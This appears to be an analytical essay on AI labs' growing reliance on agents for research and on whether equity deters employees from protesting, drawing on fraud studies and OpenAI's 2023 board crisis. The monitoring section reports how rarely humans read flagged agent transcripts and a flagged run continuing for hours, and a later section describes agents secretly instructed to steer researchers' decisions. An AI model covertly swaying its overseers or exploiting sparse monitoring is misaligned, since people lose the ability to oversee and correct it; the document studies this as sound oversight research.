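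Pistillo and colleagues conclude that companies are close to handing off all execution, are quickly handing off review, and still leave most decisions to people. The handoff would be complete once agents built their own successors without people directing, reviewing or approving the work. The paper was written to persuade American policymakers to demand more information, and it relies mostly on what the companies chose to publish. Its numbers are more useful than some of the conclusions it draws from them.

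### Writing code and running experiments

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 and more than 90% by November 2026. This share can't rise much further, so it will soon stop reflecting changes in how much the company depends on its researchers. Google has been less precise. Chan and colleagues quote its statement that staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design and research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

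Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if each line is as good as before and no wordier. Others at METR disagree. The condition about quality is also hard to meet, because when code takes almost no effort to produce, people will ask for a lot that they would never have written themselves.

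OpenAI measures agents by how long they run. Before June, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. In mid-August the organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday, and by November it used 5.7. The count includes parallel agents and their subagents, so 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of runtime, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, not three days' worth of research. Someone who sets six agents on the same bug and throws away five of the answers adds as many hours as someone who gives six agents useful jobs. Researchers also launch the agents, so the ratio could be very high even if the agents would stop soon after the researchers did.

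Researchers use agents heavily. Median use in OpenAI's research teams was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

The clearest sign that AI is replacing people at OpenAI is in technical support for researchers. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions and worked on other improvements. OpenAI also recorded fewer posts in the main channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and does not think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people.

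Agents still need help with harder tasks. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. (OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take a person, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded.) An intervention might be a one-line correction or a rescue, so this figure doesn't measure how much the help contributed. In a walkout, though, the agents would get no help from the people who had left, not even one-line corrections.

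Anthropic has similarly reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If everyone went home, much of the work would presumably stop within hours. But a session that never waited could do five times as much, so Anthropic has a strong reason to stop making sessions wait. The figure reflects how the company organises its work now, which it can change faster than it could train a better model.

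### Who reads the agents' work

Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that agents produce 50 to 100 million a week. By that estimate, people read at most one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions went to a person for review.

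These are safety checks, in which people look for agents that deceive, sabotage or break rules. They don't include researchers reading an agent's results before acting on them, or engineers reading its code before merging it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had become the bottleneck by the time Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code. People may respond by checking less. In its February documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic conceded that teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

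Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how far people could fall behind in reading what AI agents write. Ten thousand agents that each produced 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as they could read. The assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second looks too high for agents working on a real problem. When OpenAI set around 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equation, a famous problem in mathematics, they generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 41 a second each. At that rate, the agents would still write a few hundred times as much as the thousand people could read.

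This matters more for what researchers can disclose than for the work they can withhold. If the people who read the 50 transcripts refused to do so, research would continue, because the agents don't wait for them. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Those readers also see only what AI monitors have filtered and summarised, and Anthropic has not extensively tested how well the summaries or the readers work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work to find out how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security runs a similar test by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Without such a test, a would-be whistleblower can't know what the monitors failed to pass on.

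### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's index of automation comes closest to measuring who directs the research. It uses Epoch AI's proposed scale, which runs from AL0 (AI has no part in the work) to AL5 (AI is fully autonomous). Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

| Level | Who does what | Share of work |
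|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People work with little or no help from AI, or with less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Agents do large pieces under close direction, and people make the decisions and join the pieces together | Over 64% |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Agents do most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve it | 26% |
| AL5 | Agents work with full autonomy | None |

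The rise to 26% doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing off important decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to release a model, although Pistillo and colleagues interpret it that way. At AL4, a person still requests the work and approves the result, and the index sorts tasks by how independently agents do them, not by how important the tasks are. Later in their paper, Pistillo and colleagues call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

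The change has still been strikingly fast. Six months earlier, Anthropic's staff had been closely directing nearly everything AI did there. In one of its projects, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction.

The 26% total also doesn't show how agent-led tasks are spread across projects. If agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, a walkout would stall every project, but if they lead all the tasks in a quarter of the projects, those projects might continue without people. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the level for each kind of task and to identify any line of research in which agents lead every task.

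OpenAI sorted what its agents wrote by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it in August. That fits the view that people choose the direction, but word counts are a poor measure of planning, because one sentence about which experiment to try might lead an agent to write a million words of code.

### Who authorises

People still approve large training runs and releases. Pistillo and colleagues list the approvers as chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of companies' safety policies, and safety and security committees. Most researchers are not among them, so approval, the stage that AI has affected least, gives ordinary staff the least leverage, except through the advice they give.

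Even advice on research decisions increasingly comes from AI agents. In a trial at Anthropic, agents were secretly instructed to favour one option in judgement calls about research, and the people making the calls chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents swayed fewer than 86% of the decisions, but an executive who relies on an agent's briefing is in much the same position as the people in the trial. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but did not say which.

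Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028, but the two statements they cite are weaker than that. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working under human supervision. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace

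Agents could do most of the tasks without making the research much faster, so METR looked at how quickly the models were improving. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. It published its findings in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

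METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that the growth of computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI.

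The estimate depends heavily on the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also thought that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what drives the acceleration would give other companies a roadmap for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

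Anthropic's own estimates have been slightly lower. In August it reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. From one indicator in that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic published estimates of at least 1.5 and then 1.7 in its documentation for two later models. METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

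The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". OpenAI gave no multiple in September, but said that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research and that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its figures for agents' activity.

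Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked Anthropic what question one survey had used and how long people had spent on it.

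If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace:

loss without AI = 1 − 1.2/2 = 40%

METR's data can't show what Anthropic would lose without its researchers, because they were at work the whole time. Staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly by helping people, not by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish read the report as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

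The doubling therefore probably increased researchers' leverage. If they remain essential, a month's walkout would now set Anthropic back about two months of progress at the old pace, instead of one. But the same acceleration brings forward the date when agents might be able to do the research without them. It surprised some people who study it, including Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found no major bottleneck that would halt progress over the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that finding.

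### Hiring and pay

Hiring suggests that companies still need people. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, over much the same period in which Claude went from writing a few per cent of the company's code to writing nearly all of it. But many of the new employees sell or support products, and in the economist Fourie's model of a laboratory, a team grows for years before it shrinks to nothing. Headcount could therefore rise both at a company that will always need researchers and at one that will need none once AI can do a few per cent more of the tasks. Data on whether companies refill research jobs when people leave would be more informative.

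Pay has the same weakness. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*). No company would pay that much for work an agent could already do, but one might pay it for work an agent could take over in two years, if being ahead in the meantime was valuable enough. This is the temporary premium in the economist Restrepo's model.

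Offers on that scale are also weak evidence about ordinary researchers. Sanders and Schneier think technology firms are betting on AI to replace many junior and mid-level engineers while competing for a few stars. They doubt the stars are worth the pay, because studies of scientific publishing find that larger teams produce work with greater impact. Some of the pay may not reflect scarcity. Researchers accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish, so a secretive company has to pay more for the same person.

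### The experiment that nobody has published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. All the evidence the companies have published since comes from periods when their researchers were at work, so it shows how much agents do with people but not what they would do alone. Chan and colleagues think progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, but they offer that as a thought experiment.

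A company could measure its withdrawal cost directly. It might choose 20 of 40 research projects at random and, for two months, have agents continue them with the same computing power as before but no ideas, corrections or reviews from people. Safety staff would still watch the agents and could stop them, but not help them. Afterwards, researchers who did not know which projects had gone without people would decide which results were good enough to use in the company's next model. If the agents alone produced 4 useful improvements and the projects with people produced 10, the withdrawal cost would be 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

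Two months should be long enough for the agents to finish the plans people left them. Holidays already provide a crude version of the test, but a week in December is much too short to show whether agents can choose new directions.

The company would also have to hold each project's computing power constant. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the chips assigned to them fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the lost chips. Similarly, if one team walked out, the company could move that team's chips to another, and the company's total loss would be much smaller than the team's. Holding computing power constant would measure how much the company would lose in a complete walkout, when no other team could take the chips.

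Forty projects might be too few to show whether a company depends heavily on its workforce or barely needs it. Chance could easily move either count by two or three, and at the extremes the estimated loss if the workforce withdrew could be anywhere from about 15% to 85% in this example. The company would need hundreds of projects, or a finer measure than a count of improvements.

Until a company runs such a test, some of the disclosures that Pistillo and colleagues want would at least narrow the range of possible answers. One is how much computing power agents can use for experiments without human approval. An agent that needs approval for every large experiment has to stop when nobody is there to give it, however capable the agent is. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report levels of automation, but this would not require them to find out what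 happens when the researchers leave.

Even companies that know how much damage their researchers could do by stopping work have reasons not to publish the figure. If the damage would be large, researchers would learn exactly how much leverage they have. If it would be small, staff would learn that refusing to work was no longer much of a threat, and regulators would learn that the company could carry on with hardly anyone following what its agents were doing.

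## Whether company shares change what employees do

Researchers whose work a company needs may still hold back if a protest would cost them a fortune. No published study compares AI researchers who own a lot of their company with similar researchers who own little. The closest evidence comes from cases of accounting fraud, where lawsuits and newspaper reports show which companies had a whistleblower and how much stock they had given their staff.

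### Options at companies that misreported

A company that exaggerates its profits pushes its share price above what the business is worth, and employees with stock options gain until someone finds out. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether this keeps ordinary staff quiet. It compared 663 American companies accused of misreporting in 784 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2011 with companies in a large database of executive pay that had faced no such accusation.

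During the alleged misreporting, the accused companies granted rank-and-file employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the comparison companies, according to Posner's (2016) summary of the study on a legal blog. Comparisons among the accused companies bear most directly on employees' silence.

| Accused companies | Options granted during the misreporting | Options staff held |
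|---|---|---|
| An employee blew the whistle | 1.37% of shares | 3.47% of shares |
| No employee did | 2.44% of shares | 6.14% of shares |

Where nobody spoke up, staff had received 78% more options and held 77% more in total than where someone did. The differences are large, but they don't show how much less likely an employee is to report fraud if her options double, which we would need to know to make predictions about AI researchers.

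They also do not show that the options caused the silence. In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), Rajgopal said that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing. The paper is more cautious, calling its evidence "circumstantial" because its three authors could not observe why anyone had spoken or kept quiet.

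Much of the difference in grants also predated the misreporting. The accused companies had granted options on 2.17% of their shares before it began, and if the comparison companies' figure was steady over time, nearly two-thirds of the gap already existed. Fast-growing companies that are short of cash tend to pay in options, and they may also be the most tempted to misreport. Grants fell to 1.67% after the misreporting came out, as one would expect if managers had been using options to buy employees' silence, but companies caught misreporting also hire fewer people. Sloan (2016), discussing the paper, found the evidence intriguing but "puzzling in several respects" and asked for research that would rule out other explanations.

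Some later researchers ran experiments, which avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who has which kind of stock. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions*, compared managers paid in restricted stock with managers paid in unrestricted stock. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report fraud when the reward for reporting it was large, and less likely without a large reward.

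In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft they marked as under substantial revision, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people to imagine discovering a fraud. They varied whether the person's options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options were currently worth anything. People with valuable options were more willing to report the fraud than people with worthless ones if the options would vest soon, but less willing if they would vest much later. The first result doesn't fit the idea that money simply buys silence, which would make people with valuable options about to vest the least willing to report.

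One reason may be that they planned to sell their shares first. Half of the participants who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud if they could, which would be insider trading. These answers are hypothetical, and it is easier to say you would speak up than to do it. But the draft suggests that the chance to sell affects whether people speak up, separately from how much stock they own.

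### Rewards and retaliation

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who had exposed 216 alleged frauds that came to light at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find whoever had set events in motion, who was often not the person the press made famous. For example, they credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as its whistleblower.

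Of the frauds that a company's own managers or board did not reveal, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and auditors 10.5%. The true share for employees may be higher, since a journalist who got the credit could have had a secret tip from an employee.

Money made a difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In healthcare, where companies do a lot of business with the government, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for how heavily the state regulated an industry and how many layers of management its companies had. But the whole sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers.

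The same study includes a small test of shares. Employees with large option holdings might behave like investors and want a fraud exposed before it got worse, so Dyck and colleagues tried counting them together with investors and their agents. They found no sign that a financial stake made people more likely to expose fraud, whether or not these employees were included. But holdings counted as large if a company's staff had more than $6,699 in options on average. Anthropic's staff had about $44 million in equity each when the company listed, about 6,500 times as much. Holdings that large might have a decisive effect even though the study found none for smaller ones, and no study has covered sums of that size.

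Whistleblowers also face retaliation. More than a third of the employees in the sample hid their identity, and 82% of those who gave their names said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees sent regulators more complaints about workplace safety after large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. The additional complaints had substance, since regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, an earlier version of the same study, estimated that complaints would rise by 36.9% if whistleblowers never lost their jobs, though this extrapolates far beyond the benefit increases it observed. Money from shares that an AI researcher has already sold should have much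 the same effect as higher benefits.

Both Dyck et al. and Call et al. could study only frauds that came to light. If generous options kept a whole workforce quiet and the fraud never surfaced, neither study would include it, so both may understate how effectively shares discourage employees from reporting fraud.

### How far this applies to lawful but risky AI development

Some of these findings should apply to AI companies. Employees know things that outsiders don't, colleagues and managers punish people who speak up, and the severity of the punishment affects how many do. But most of the conduct that worries AI researchers is legal, which changes the incentives to speak up in several ways.

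Exposing a fraud reliably hurts shareholders, because the fraud had inflated the share price. Dyck and colleagues found that shares fell by about 20% on average in the two days around an exposure. Employees with options can lose a much larger fraction. If the exercise price is $80 and the shares fall from $100 to $80, a shareholder loses a fifth of her money, while an option holder loses the entire $20 per share she would have gained by exercising. Options that a company grants while it is misreporting have exercise prices close to the inflated share price, so an exposure would wipe them out. Options with exercise prices of a few dollars, such as those of Anthropic's early staff, would lose only a slightly larger percentage of their value than the shares.

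A warning that a model is dangerous may not lower the share price. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it delayed training a model for safety reasons. If staff expect a warning to do little damage to the price, their shares give them little reason to keep quiet, and the fraud studies would overstate how much shares discourage warnings.

Other differences suggest that the fraud studies understate how much shares discourage AI researchers from speaking up. Fraud is illegal, so an employee who knows about it may be liable if she says nothing. In 35% of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues knew the whistleblower's identity, avoiding liability seemed to be part of the motive. She may also be able to claim a reward for reporting it. A researcher who thinks that a lawful training run is reckless usually has no such liability to avoid or reward to claim, so she has less reason to risk the value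 of her shares.

Danger is also harder to establish than fraud. An accountant who finds invented sales can be nearly certain of the fraud, whereas a researcher has to judge how likely a model is to do serious harm. The less certain the facts, the easier it is for someone with a lot of shares to sincerely believe that the risk is acceptable. Fraud also tends to collapse eventually, which gives staff a reason to get out early. Staff at an AI company may be right to think that a risky project will probably benefit them, even if it is a bad gamble for everyone else.

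Two studies come closer to AI development because they deal with harm to the public or with decisions that are usually lawful. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a laboratory experiment on law-breaking that benefits a firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to report the law-breaking and did little to weaken their other reasons for reporting it. The prospect of other people's judgement raised reporting in some conditions and lowered it in others. The behaviour was still illegal, but the victims were outsiders, as they would be if an AI model caused a disaster.

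Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies did more to manage their reported earnings when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options. The companies did this by changing what the business does ("real activities"), for example by cutting research spending to meet a profit target, rather than by making accounting adjustments. This suggests that stock can influence the ordinary, legal choices staff make at work, and not just whether they report a crime. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a tester who settles for one round of checks when two would delay a release.

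### Five days at OpenAI

The best-known use of leverage by AI staff took place at OpenAI and lasted from a Friday to the following Tuesday night. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the company, including the for-profit arm in which staff held equity. The directors' duty was to the company's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

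On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Greg Brockman, the president, left the same day. McCauley and other directors then heard reports that the two men were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report on her testimony.

Altman's dismissal interrupted a tender offer in which Thrive Capital and other investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December. GZERO Media put the company's previous valuation, in April, at $29 billion, so an employee whose stake was worth $1 million then could hope to sell it for nearly $3 million. The investors had not yet wired any money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" unless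 Altman came back.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, but the talks failed. Altman texted Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The board replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Late Sunday or early Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. It was also willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff.

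**Monday 20 November.** Nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened in a letter to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, according to another Fortune report (2023). Murati signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to remove Altman and now said he deeply regretted it. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that Thrive was pressing ahead with its purchase of employees' shares, assuming it could lure Altman back. Employees therefore stood to be paid for their shares if the board met their demands.

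By **Tuesday 21 November**, at least 725 of about 770 employees (94%) had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Late that night OpenAI reinstated Altman. McCauley and Helen Toner, another director who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. The Information soon reported that the share sale was back on track and that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, perhaps more. If current employees sold the full $1 billion, they would receive an average of $1.3 million each.

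The departures would have stopped close to 100% of the company's research, since the 45 remaining employees could hardly have done any. But the staff also had an unusual advantage. Microsoft had offered them jobs together, so they could threaten to move the research and keep their salaries. Researchers who wanted to slow AI down would have no such offer, because a competitor has little reason to hire hundreds of people to do less research.

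The employees used their leverage against OpenAI's directors, the only people there with a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit. Whether this harmed the public depends on whether the directors were right about Altman, and the employees may have rescued the company from a bad decision. Staff with enough leverage to overrule an executive can also overrule the board that is supposed to restrain him, whether or not the board is right.

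### Why nearly everyone signed

The timing makes money the obvious explanation, and some employees later said so. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report that current and former staff had little wish to join Microsoft. They thought it was bureaucratic, and they expected to lose money by moving, because a tender offer at an $86 billion valuation was about to let them cash in some of their options. If so, the threat to leave was largely a bluff, and many signers wanted to stay at OpenAI with Altman in charge and the tender offer intact.

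The tender offer can't have influenced every signer equally, though. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so around half of the people who signed had been there for less than a year and would have had little or no vested equity to sell that December. They still stood to gain if their unvested equity kept its new value, so this weakens the claim that people signed to save their payout more than it weakens the broader claim that equity influenced them.

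Sutskever is the clearest evidence that loyalty doesn't fully explain the signatures on the letter demanding Altman's return. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and had written a memo to the board describing Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". He then signed the letter, and Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report his testimony that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Since he signed despite having written that memo, a signature is poor evidence that the signer trusted Altman.

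Not everyone who worked at OpenAI continued to trust Altman. In an April 2025 court filing, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called him "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. Altman testified in 2026 that he was honest and trustworthy.

The employees had much less information than the directors did. In 2026 Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said there was no single cause. In November 2023 the board told staff almost none of this, while Altman and Brockman were apparently giving their side over the phone. It was sensible for employees that weekend to distrust directors who had removed a popular chief executive and wouldn't say why. If the directors had published Sutskever's memo on the Friday, fewer people might have signed,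 though they may have had legal reasons not to publish it, or sources to protect.

Fear that the company would collapse is the hardest motive to separate from money. In their letter, employees complained that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That was a coherent position for a director who thought OpenAI had become dangerous, but it threatened an employee's job, work, colleagues and shares all at once. An employee who believed in the work and one who wanted to protect $3 million would both have signed the letter that Monday.

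The letter can't show whether equity led the staff to sign, because 94% of them did. That leaves few non-signers to compare with the signers on how much equity they had or how closely they had worked with Altman. The later signatures are also weaker evidence than the first ones, since anyone still holding out on Tuesday was defying almost all of their colleagues. The 2026 testimony is some evidence of a few senior people's motives, but they testified two and a half years later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and several had reputations to defend. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was not deciding why the staff had signed.

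Equity probably helped make the response so fast and so nearly unanimous, but it seems unlikely to have been enough by itself. The unexplained dismissal of a popular leader would have caused a revolt at many companies, even without a share sale. In most disputes with management, cautious employees stay out to protect their savings, but the tender offer gave them a financial reason to sign.

Some staff came to regret the results. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024 the company dissolved her team, and she left because she saw no other job there that would let her do the same work. The old board might not have prevented this, but after November 2023 any director who considered defying the chief executive knew they could be replaced for it.

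### The exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI's staff learned from a Vox report by Kelsey Piper that the company had been using equity to keep former employees quiet. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity, which employees normally keep. Employees could lose more the longer they had worked there and the more the company had grown.

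Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, refused. The New York Times reported that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he has said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. His stake was small compared with the average Anthropic employee's. But on a logarithmic scale of wealth, giving up 85% is nearly three times as large a loss as giving up half. A researcher's decision may depend less on the size of her stake than on how much she would have left without it.

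Kokotajlo's refusal doesn't show how many people would make the same choice. The public heard about him because he refused, while those who signed had promised not to mention the agreement. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the signers would otherwise have criticised it, and some would surely have kept quiet anyway, out of friendship or because they had no complaints.

Within a day of the first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo no longer had to give anything up. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise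 the company, except where the promise was mutual.

A handful of people, with some documents and one news organisation, had forced a change in about a week, without anybody threatening to stop work. It helped that the staff's financial interest aligned with the public's. Every employee expected to leave one day, and a clause that let the company cancel vested equity made everyone's shares less secure. An engineer could object to it purely out of self-interest, and many probably did. The episode doesn't show whether they would have objected as strongly to a practice that harmed the public but raised the share price, because nobody had to choose between the public's interest and their own.

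In their fraud research, Call and colleagues had to infer from patterns in option grants that companies might use stock to buy silence. OpenAI put the exchange in writing, and its managers evidently thought that the threat of losing equity would deter at least some former employees from speaking.

### DeepMind's founders in 2014 and 2017

The founders of DeepMind chose between money and control twice, and the two choices support different conclusions. Lovely, drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, writes that in 2014 they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much as Google's. They thought Mark Zuckerberg did not share their ethical concerns, and he refused to accept a clause guaranteeing independent oversight of their technology. They took the lower offer in return for a promise about how the buyer would use their work.

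In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, but stayed after it raised pay and stock awards. They were in a weaker position than in 2014, when they still owned DeepMind and had two buyers competing for it. By 2017 Google owned the company, its research and the computers it ran on, so the founders could resign but couldn't take DeepMind with them. Their decision to stay therefore doesn't show that three years of being rich had changed them.

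*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated with Google for years over greater independence, until Google ended the talks that spring. The raise may have made staying comfortable enough that the founders kept negotiating instead of leaving, without persuading them that Google should control the technology. By the time the talks failed, they had no deadline left to enforce.

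The seven founders of Anthropic did leave leadership positions at OpenAI. They could do so because investors were willing to fund a new laboratory, and they probably ended up far richer than if they had stayed. Their departure shows that senior researchers will give up a stake in a company they disagree with, but these founders replaced theirs with a stake in a competitor. Neither they nor DeepMind's founders had to choose between keeping their shares and stopping work they believed to be dangerous, which is the choice that matters most for the public.

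### Separating the money from everything else

The evidence is strongest where a payment depended on what people did. Healthcare employees could collect a reward for reporting fraud, and many more of them reported it. OpenAI's former staff could lose vested equity if they refused to sign away their right to criticise the company, and its current staff could expect their share sale to go ahead only if Altman returned. The evidence is much weaker on whether owning shares with no such condition changes what people do. The main support is a correlation that the researchers who found it called circumstantial, and experiments found effects in both directions.

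Shares therefore probably make employees more likely to side with the company when they expect their protest to lower the share price, and less likely to do so once they have sold enough to stop worrying. No study measures an effect that would apply to AI researchers, whose holdings are thousands of times larger than any in the research on fraud. Multiplying the effect found in that research by 6,500 would not give a useful estimate, because reluctance to speak cannot grow in proportion to holdings that large.

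Someone could get closer to an answer by comparing employees whose shares differ by luck. Suppose a company grants every new engineer $1 million of stock, and its valuation triples in a funding round, as OpenAI's did between April and the autumn of 2023. An engineer who joined the week before the round gets three times as many shares as one who joined the week after. If the company later becomes thirty times as valuable as it was before the round, the first has $30 million and the second has $10 million. The two are probably similar people with similar jobs and worries about AI, and differ mainly in how much their shares are worth.

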